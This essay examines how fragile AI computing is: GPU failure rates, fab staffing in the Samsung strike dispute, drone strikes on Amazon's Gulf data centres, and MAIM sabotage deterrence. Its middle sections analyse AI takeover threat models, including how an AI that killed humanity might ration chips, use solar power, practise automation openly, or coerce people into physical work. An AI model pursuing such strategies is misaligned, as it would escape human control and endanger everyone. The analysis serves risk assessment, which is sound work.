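Companies spread the cost of their GPUs over five or six years in their accounts, according to Fortune (2026), but an investor it quotes thinks the chips' real life is much shorter. The investor means economic life, which ends when a chip no longer earns enough to cover its costs, though the chip can work long after that. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work. A company short of electricity might therefore throw out A100s that still work.

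Estimates of physical life vary widely. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. It comes from an unnamed Google architect by way of an anonymous investor. Goedecke suspects that a firm paid the architect for the interview, which would reward confident answers. The same article by Shilov also contains a better-founded number. In Meta's Llama 3 run, faults in GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so

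yearly failure rate = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

This probably overstates how many GPUs fail permanently, because some work again after a reset. It could also understate the failure rate for older chips, since the run covered less than two months of each chip's life.

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) analyses 19,319 of its older GPUs, 4,220 of which (22%) had a recorded failure. Many of the failures came after about three and a half years, so the rate was not constant. Cooling seems to have made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (2026) finds that GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, which is where the cold air came in, according to Goedecke. Over 95% of the GPUs at the bottom survived three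 years. Their six-year survival rate was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst.

Titan's chips drew much less power than today's, but there is some evidence for newer chips too. Google says some of its TPUs are still in full use after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit from the impression that their hardware lasts, but a maximum lifespan of three years is still hard to reconcile with these records.

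### What a fab needs staff for

Fabs need many more people than data centres. In May 2026, nearly 48,000 of Samsung's memory-chip workers were preparing to strike for 18 days over bonuses, according to Singal. A one-day action in April had already cut output during the affected shift by 58% in the business that makes chips for other companies, and by 18% in memory. The analyst Arun Mampazhy told Singal that even a highly automated line has points where people must check the quality before it can proceed.

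Korean law requires work that prevents damage to equipment and materials to continue during a strike. On 18 May, a court in Suwon ruled that at Samsung this work included loading new wafers and managing their flow through the fab (Song, 2026, *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks*). Loading new wafers looks like ordinary production, so the court interpreted maintenance very broadly. It also ordered the unions to keep safety systems, including fire protection, ventilation and drainage, at their usual staffing (Financial News, 2026, *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead*).

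Samsung had asked for at least 7,000 people to stay at work. Song reports that figure as the requirement, but Financial News writes that the court named no number. The union argued that weekend staffing would be enough. By 14 May, more than 43,000 workers, over half of the chip division, had signed up for the strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*. The division therefore had fewer than about 86,000 people, so 7,000 would have been at least 8% of it.

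Days before the strike was due to start, Samsung reportedly began feeding in fewer wafers and put lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby. An analyst at KB Securities estimated that after an 18-day stoppage, the lines would need another two to three weeks to stabilise. Samsung then agreed to put 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit towards bonuses, and the workers called off the strike. It is therefore still unknown whether 7,000 people would have been enough, or more than enough, to keep the fabs from harm.

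### The argument that an AI would doom itself

This dependence bears on a well-known fear about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that an AI that did this would probably doom itself as well. Its argument has four premises:

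1. The hardware that an AI runs on wears out. AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of about five to seven years.
2. Replacing it takes a supply chain that spans the world, as well as a working electricity grid.
3. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people hold through practice and pass on through apprenticeship.
4. An AI could be confident of replacing all these people only if it had tested its own ability to do their work, and people would notice such tests.

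The argument applies only to an AI that wants to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survives, but points out that it would have less reason to kill everyone to gain power.

The conclusion also applies only to sudden killing. A former Google data centre support worker made a similar case in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, arguing that most people never see how often computers break and need repair. The essay quotes a reply from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought this was a good argument against killing people suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work until nobody needed them.

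One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it never considers the problem from the AI's side. The reader argued that an AI would look for ways around these obstacles, and that many partial solutions are fairly obvious. On this view, an AI would clearly need people at first, and the useful question is how long it would need them.

### Rationing the chips that already exist

Suppose that everybody disappears, that power and cooling somehow continue, and that nobody repairs anything. If accelerators fail at a constant rate,

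share still working after t years = (1 − yearly failure rate)^t

At the 9% rate from the Llama 3 run, 52% of them still work after seven years:

| Yearly failure rate | Working after 3 years | Working after 7 years | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (close to Titan's GPUs at the bottom of the cabinet) | 94% | 87% | 34 years |
| 9% (Llama 3 run) | 75% | 52% | 7 years |
| 20% (a pessimistic assumption) | 51% | 21% | 3 years |

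The formula ignores ageing, which would make the later failures happen sooner. It also assumes that when one GPU in a server fails, software can keep using the others. But Wen and colleagues write that a single failed component normally stops the whole machine. If it always did, a server with eight GPUs would have a 47% chance of surviving the first year (0.91^8), and half of the servers would be down after 11 months.

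An AI could make the chips last much longer by running fewer at a time. If it ran all of them, a tenth would still work after 24 years at the 9% rate. If it ran only a tenth from the start and kept the rest switched off as spares, it would use up 0.9% of the original stock each year. At that rate the spares would last a century, but stored electronics also age, so a decade or two seems realistic. Software can switch on spare servers remotely, so this plan needs no physical work.

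A commenter on *You are Underestimating* suggested keeping spares on standby in this way, and expected fans, disks and capacitors to fail before the silicon. But in Meta's records, GPUs and their memory caused far more interruptions than cooling did, although Meta had staff who could replace a worn fan in time.

Running on a small share of the chips would also be a real loss to the AI, because it could hardly grow. But it could still run existing models, which takes far fewer accelerators than training a new frontier model, and it could skip the planned upgrades that make up most of the work in Turyshev's estimate. The lifetime of chips is therefore a weak reason to expect an early end.

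### How long power and cooling would last

If left unattended, the chips would probably outlast their electricity supply by years. A large grid would probably fail within days or weeks, though nobody has tested how long a modern one would run without people. Workers in control rooms and power stations constantly correct small problems, coal and gas plants need fuel, and a line damaged by a storm or a fault stays out of service until a crew arrives.

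A data centre would then depend on its own generators. If it had enough diesel for two days at full load, cutting its demand to a tenth would make the fuel last less than 20 days, because generators use more fuel per unit of electricity at low load. A site with its own gas turbines could keep running until the pipeline stopped delivering gas or the turbines needed servicing.

Cooling could fail within hours, as it did at the CME site, where people had to bring in temporary equipment. Bad coolant does its damage over months. A lightly loaded site would cope better because it would have spare pumps and chillers and much less heat to remove.

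| Part of the system | Rough time without people | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | Minutes | They run out of charge |
| Diesel generators | Days, or weeks at low load | They run out of fuel or need service |
| Public grid | Days to weeks | Faults that nobody repairs, and lack of fuel |
| Cooling | Hours to months | A stopped pump, frost, loss of water or clogged channels |
| Accelerators | Years | Failed chips and memory |

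Apart from the last row, these are judgements, and an AI with time to prepare could change them. Solar panels need no fuel and can work for decades. A server with eight H100 GPUs draws perhaps 10 kilowatts. If panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, the server would need 50 kilowatts of panels, about as much as ten houses with solar roofs have, plus batteries for the night. The world has enough panels and servers to keep a small number of AI systems going this way.

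However, something would have to collect the panels, wire them up and keep them clean. An AI with even a few capable robots might use them to repair each other and slowly build up from there. Without any robots, it would have to run on whatever was already connected when the people died. So whether working robots exist at that moment matters much more than how often GPUs fail.

### Skill that nobody has written down

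Repairing servers and wiring solar panels is much easier than making new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings prevent which problems on a particular machine would be gone.

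Some of the evidence from real fabs supports this. Few engineers could check the lithography machines after the Kumamoto earthquake, and TSMC drew on its experience in Taiwan to achieve a high yield in Arizona.

Cotra gives two reasons why AI might acquire this knowledge anyway. Companies could train AI systems on the work itself, because automating it would be profitable. Later systems might also learn well enough from textbooks and experiments to do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve by trial and error.

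HardwareDx is a small example of a model trained on maintenance work itself. Google trained it partly on records of what technicians had tried and whether the machine then passed its tests. Experts also had to label faulty parts, which took many months for each type of machine. After learning from H100 machines, the model needed only a tenth as much data to perform well on the newer H200 as a model trained from scratch. Software could therefore carry some of the technicians' skill over to new hardware.

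The system still couldn't safely experiment in the way Cotra imagines. One version rejects repairs that technicians have rarely tried, because an unusual action could damage the hardware. Trial and error would be even more expensive in a fab, where a mistake may show up only months later in the finished chips.

### Practising in secret, or in the open

AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI tries to run a fab or a power grid by itself, since this is far easier to see than whether an AI is lying about its goals. This argument is convincing if the AI has to practise in secret, but it might not have to. In a January 2026 post, Cotra predicts that AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that will be faster and cheaper. AI would then practise this work openly, as part of normal business.

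If data centres are automated openly, people can at least see it happening. The former Google worker suggests in the essay that a fully automated data centre that can keep itself running without the global supply chain would be a warning sign.

An AI could also persuade, pay or force people to do the physical work. AI Impacts doubts that this would work for the whole supply chain, because a very large and scattered group would have to cooperate. Lee can imagine that, at least a decade before robots can replace workers, AI systems will direct them through cameras and earpieces, so that they need no expertise. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this.

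How serious this possibility is depends on how many people AI systems need. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, coerced workers or willing helpers could be enough to sustain an AI takeover. Lee expects the number to stay far higher, because people would still have to do the awkward parts of jobs such as mining and repairing cables, and they would have to be near each mine and cable.

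### When could AI do without people?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if, after the death of every human, it could maintain itself and go on making more copies indefinitely. This asks for more than survival on rationed chips, because lasting growth takes new mines, fabs and power stations. The two forecasts are far apart:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years; middle estimate 50 years |
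| Extreme possibilities | Might happen within 5 years | 10 to 20% chance that it never happens |
| What mainly holds robots back | Their intelligence | Their hands, durability and repair cost |
| What would change the forecast | No progress in general-purpose robots, or little new automation in making and powering chips | Fast growth in the number of humanoid robots, or a sharp fall in their cost and need for repair |

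Lee's main reason is that physical machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, Lee saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere. They are still uncommon, though they needed no technical breakthrough. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations long before they were reliable enough to use without a driver. A humanoid robot that needs a repair every week would not be worth its cost, whereas a human body can work for decades.

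Cotra replies that software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars and probably is for robots too. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots each year, so better AI could make existing hardware useful. Cotra also considers a route that avoids ordinary robots, in which a very intelligent AI directs laboratory work leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

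The number of robots that an AI would need also separates the two. If production doubles every year,

robots built after n years = first year's production × (2^n − 1)

If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, the total passes one million in the seventh year. Lee thinks fully replacing people would require between 100 million and a billion robots, which would take 13 to 17 years to build. Cotra speaks of millions. If production tripled every year, reaching 100 million would take nine years. These totals count every robot ever built, so they overstate the number in use if robots wear out quickly.

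This delay would remain even after a sudden leap in ability. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, point out that software can spread almost instantly, while factories have to build each robot from physical components.

In a later post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones towards full automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Farming has not reached adequacy despite its machinery, because nothing would grow to harvest if every farmer stopped work. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. Chip and power production would follow later, mainly as companies build enough robots and other equipment for AI to operate. The 10-year forecast therefore depends heavily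 on AI research speeding up first.

### What robots can do now

The most relevant trials are Meta's tests of robots for data centre repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on interviews by the magazine WIRED, reports that a pair of two-armed robots have practised cabling in Iowa since June 2025. Other machines reseat components or switch servers off and on. In August 2026, the cabling robots were still slower than people and worked under supervision. Meta had also acknowledged internally that robots couldn't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

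Simpler robots are in regular use. Meta has some that move racks and others that track inventory. The inventory robots struggle with corners and loose cables, and their cameras can't distinguish green lights from red ones. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) describes four-legged robots that patrol data centres as guards. A Meta worker told WIRED that robots able to swap cables could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, saw many trials but "no provable working solution".

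These results largely fit both Cotra's and Lee's views. Companies are now trying to automate physical work that technicians used to think was safe, which is the progress Cotra expects. The results also fit Lee's prediction that robots will take over most of a job while a person does the rest.

The remaining share may matter less for servers than Lee suggests. At a 9% annual failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 25 GPU failures a day. If robots could repair 99% of them, about one failure every four days would go unrepaired. If each one put an eight-GPU server out of use, the cluster would lose about 90 of its 12,500 servers a year, or 0.7%. It could run like that for decades, as long as it had spare parts.

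A similar failure rate would be much more dangerous in equipment that many servers share. If robots can't repair a main switchboard or a blocked cooling loop, the whole site may stop. Turyshev's plan for an uncrewed data centre therefore sets a stricter standard. No more than about one operation in 1,000 should still need outside help after the robots have retried it or sent another robot, and large sites should aim for one in 10,000.

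Fabs are a harder test, although they are already among the most automated factories. Lee suspects that they have automated most of their routine work, leaving people to handle unusual problems. The Samsung dispute only partly supports this, because the court's list of essential work included the regular loading of wafers. Cotra would like someone to map which tasks people and robots do at TSMC and in power plants, and to track how the number of essential people changes. This would help settle the disagreement more than another demonstration of a humanoid robot would.

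## Does fragility make AI computing easy to disable?

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but someone could also cause one on purpose. How hard it is to disable AI computing depends on whether the target is one site or a whole country. Interrupting one site stops its computers for hours or months. Denying a country computing power is far harder, because it requires removing most of what the country has and keeping it from replacing the loss for years. The war on Iran has provided real-world evidence about single sites, but the evidence about whole countries comes only from arguments and models.

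### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from putting out fires. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

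Amazon's cloud business, AWS, splits each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers can spread their systems over several zones to survive the loss of one. In the UAE, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. Bahrain lost one zone in March. A second AWS site there was damaged in April, as EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports, and the whole region went offline.

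Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* keeps copies of Amazon's status updates, which show how the outlook for Bahrain worsened:

| Date | What Amazon expected in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| First updates | Recovery within "many hours" |
| 2 March | At least a day, then a "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data stored only in Bahrain; next update in early 2027 |

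The date of the April update comes from the database company MongoDB. Amazon also gave up on restoring data stored only in one of the three UAE zones, but it was still working on the other two and replacing damaged equipment. Sentivel listed both regions as having a major outage in mid-November, more than eight months after the first strikes.

Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial firms were running again within days, after moving to Amazon facilities on other continents. Its own website also came back after a move, though staff had to restore missing data by hand from local copies. One large bank's app and contact centre were still down at that point.

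Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers moved their systems out of Bahrain between the March and April disruptions, as Amazon had advised. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) records that systems left there could no longer be moved or backed up. Customers with copies elsewhere could restore from them, but anything stored only in Bahrain was lost.

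Amazon said the damage had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. This was a common-mode failure, because the zones were separate but exposed to the same war.

These regions served ordinary cloud customers, and no report describes a large AI training run there. A trained model would be easy to save in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 27 minutes. Destroying a data centre therefore destroys a model only if nobody has kept a copy elsewhere, but the accelerators are much harder to replace.

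EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the strikes and a sharp rise in insurance costs. But Tahir Gok, a consultant who ranked the Middle East among the strongest data centre markets at the start of the year, now says "we need to wait and see". Repeated attacks could reduce future computing by driving investors away, even if each one did little damage.

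### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known policy argument built on this kind of fragility predates the strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks:

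1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states will therefore try to disable a project that seems close to building one.
3. They will be able to, because AI projects are easier to damage than to defend.
4. Each state can foresee this, so none will risk an open race for dominance.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from a major power. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be harder, and adding many more chips later would be nearly impossible. Even then, a rival could threaten something else that the state values.

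Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and want to make it safer. They propose that states say in advance what they would do and at what point, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want states to build large AI data centres far from cities and to allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Finally, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the US and the Soviet Union once limited their missile defences. These steps might postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

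The Gulf strikes support part of the third step, because a rich and experienced company lost several sites at once and had not restored them half a year later. But deterrence also requires the state to believe that its whole AI effort would fall far enough behind to make the race pointless.

### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI would deter it. They argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A country may also be unable to tell how capable its rival's system is. Sabotage might fail because owners can rebuild data centres and developers can move training elsewhere. The threat may not be believable either. In 2018, the US declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons,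 so China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to these objections by name. They propose drawing the line at a large number of AI systems doing AI research without people, which is fairly easy to recognise. They say that in most projections such a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.

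They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM means stopping a project before it succeeds and so doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. They blame the risk of escalation on the race to superintelligence itself, and argue that clear rules would make that race less dangerous.

Their answer on rebuilding is weaker. They point out that AI hardware is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on supply chains that powerful states could block "for months or years". They accept that this would only delay rebuilding, and hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with proper verification.

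*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that delay is too weak a threat. A state that expects to gain world dominance, or fears that a rival will, may accept a delay and carry on. A stronger threat would have to involve attacks on things other than AI projects, which would make a wider war more likely. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, because other states can observe these activities more easily.

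How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the US when they wrote. A two-year delay would turn that lead into an 18-month deficit if China's own projects continued undisturbed, but they probably wouldn't, since the US could retaliate. MIRI underrates the possibility that a temporary setback could decide a close race, but the attacker could not count on benefiting.

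### A model of the delay

A quantitative model from 2026 tries to estimate how long such a setback would last. It has four main inputs:

1. The amount of effective computing needed to reach a given level of AI. Effective computing is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so halving the computing that a task needs counts the same as doubling the hardware.
2. A forecast of the world's AI computing, divided between countries. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% as access to foreign chips tightens.
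3. A model of software progress, in which researchers need computing for the experiments that make software more efficient.
4. The attack, defined by the share of a country's computing that it destroys, whether it is repeated, and whether chip production stops too.

The model compares when a country would reach the target with and without the attack. Its overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years.

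Destroying data centres alone achieves little. Even if a country loses 90% of its computing, the effect fades quickly because so much new equipment is on its way. Stopping chip production has a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if it happens before the country has installed the chips it needs. Doing both makes the effect last longer without raising the peak much. The largest delays come from attacks that continue for years against everything the country rebuilds.

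Governments can also reduce the delay by pooling the computing that survives. In the model, a government can give 90% of the remaining computing to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. Suppose this company had a quarter of the country's computing and an attack destroyed 70% of the total. It would receive 0.9 × 30% = 27% of the original total, slightly more than the 25% it had before. Other companies and their customers would bear the loss. In the model, pooling almost cancels the effect of some large attacks, and after some smaller ones the leading company ends up ahead of its original schedule.

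The model's author concludes that such attacks would be a poor way to keep the peace. They would have to succeed against dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons. An attacker that stopped the world's chip production would also lose its own supply. Any time gained would be less useful, because the victim would probably move its AI work into secret military projects and pay less attention to safety.

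### Why replacement matters so much

These results follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a country's computing capacity triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. Tripling means adding twice the original capacity within a year. If the new machines arrive at a steady pace, replacing the lost 90% takes 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 years, or less than six months. If deliveries start slowly and speed up during the year, it takes about seven months.

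The country is then back where it started but still behind its plan. With accelerating deliveries,

computing after t years = original stock × (3^t − share destroyed)

| Computing needed, compared with the original stock | Reached without the attack | Reached after losing 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | At once | After 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 times as much | After 12 months | After 15 months | 3 months |
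| 9 times as much | After 24 months | After 25 months | 1 month |

The more computing a project needs, the less the attack delays it, because the lost machines are a smaller share of the total required. This pattern depends on computing growing rapidly. If it only doubled each year, replacing the lost 90% would take 11 months, and at 20% annual growth it would take three and a half years. A country whose AI industry had stopped expanding would be much easier to set back.

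If chip production also stops for two years and then resumes at its old pace, every delay in the table grows by two years, so nearly all of the setback comes from the halt in production. If production stops but the data centres survive, a project that needs three times the present computing is two years late, but one that can use existing machines isn't delayed. This is why, in the model, stopping production matters less as more chips are installed.

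A two-year stop is an assumption. Fabs have recovered from past accidents in days to months, but none of those accidents destroyed several leading fabs at once.

If an attacker also kept destroying 90% of all new machines, the country would always have a tenth of its planned computing. If planned computing triples each year, the country would stay 2.1 years behind its plan. But such a campaign would amount to a long war, and the country under attack would respond before two years had passed.

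### Missing power equipment, staff and investors

The model's delays are too short because it counts only chips, leaving out the infrastructure they need and the loss of skilled staff. Chips may not be the slowest part to replace. A new accelerator needs a building, a grid connection and cooling, and waiting times for some power equipment already run to years. If those parts were destroyed too, replacement chips could arrive on time and sit unused. Skilled staff would also be needed to repair damaged sites while opening new ones.

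The model's funding assumption shifts its result in the same direction. It assumes that the country keeps building at the planned rate, with the government paying if private investors pull out. Investors have mostly stayed in the Gulf so far, but the damage there was small compared with losing 90% of a country's computing.

The delays are also shorter because the model assumes that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that software improves very quickly near the end. If software improved more slowly, the lost hardware would matter for longer. For example, a tenth of the hardware could do the original work after 2.1 years if software efficiency tripled each year, but after 3.3 years if it doubled. The estimate of one to five years is therefore rough, and it could be too low if power equipment proved hard to replace.

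Amazon's experience is consistent with the finding that a country recovers quickly. Its Gulf sites have been out of service for longer than the seven months in the table, but the company committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A company's total capacity can exceed its old level while damaged buildings remain unrepaired. Amazon also has little reason to hurry back into a region where drones may strike again.

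### Spreading computing over many sites

The UAE had planned a single AI campus of 5 gigawatts, several times the size of today's largest site. It will now probably build a network of data centres across the country instead, according to four people quoted in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are also considering air defences, stronger concrete, additional backup power and cooling, and placing some facilities underground. The first phase, of 1 gigawatt, is expected to go ahead largely as planned. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

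Spreading computing across many sites limits how much a single event can destroy. A country with ten equal sites loses 10% of its computing if one is destroyed. The sites also have to be far enough apart to face different dangers, as the loss of two zones in Bahrain showed. A network confined to the UAE would protect against a strike on one campus, but much less against a long war in the Gulf.

For running finished models, dispersal costs little in performance, because each site can answer users with its own copy. Training is harder. Suppose that two distant sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange gradients after every 20-second step. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send two terabytes:

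| Speed of the link | Time to send two terabytes | Compared with a 20-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 80% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 8% |

Doing some of the exchange during the calculation would reduce this delay. Distance adds little to it, since light takes only about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The expense comes from the link's capacity.

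The sites could instead exchange results once every 100 steps. The exchanges would then take less than 1% of the training time, even over the slower link. Google's tests of looser coordination, described earlier, went well but used much smaller models. Its Gemini 2.5 run showed that training across several data centres is already practical for companies that can afford the network.

More sites also mean more interruptions. If each of ten sites is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is out 9.6% of the time. Dispersal therefore works best with software that lets a training run continue at the remaining sites. Ten small sites are also more expensive than one large one, because each needs its own grid connection, backup equipment and technicians.

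### Spare parts and faster repair

A country can also reduce its losses by recovering sooner:

computing lost = share destroyed × time to restore it

If one of ten equal sites is out for a year, the country loses 10% of a year's computing. Restoring the site in six months would halve the loss to 5%, as would spreading the same computing over 20 sites. For a site that trains models, faster repair may well be cheaper than adding sites, because it doesn't require more network capacity.

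Spare power and cooling equipment is a good first thing to stockpile, because it can take longer to obtain than chips and stays useful for many years. If sites used standard designs, several could share one set of spares, stored away from all of them. A large reserve of accelerators makes less sense, because newer chips soon do the same work with less electricity. Stocks of materials have already helped fabs during the helium shortage. Trained repair crews also matter, because someone has to install the spares.

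Copies of data and models are the cheapest protection, and in the Gulf they determined whether the result was a few days' interruption or a permanent loss. Amazon says many of its Bahrain customers now run their systems from other parts of the world.

Some of these protections conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, because fortifying one could look like preparing to bid for dominance. The UAE has a more ordinary reason to disperse and bury its data centres, since drones have already hit two in the country. If the US or China did the same, a rival could hardly tell from the outside whether it was trying to survive a regional war or to build a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Inspections could help, but dispersal would give inspectors many more sites to visit.
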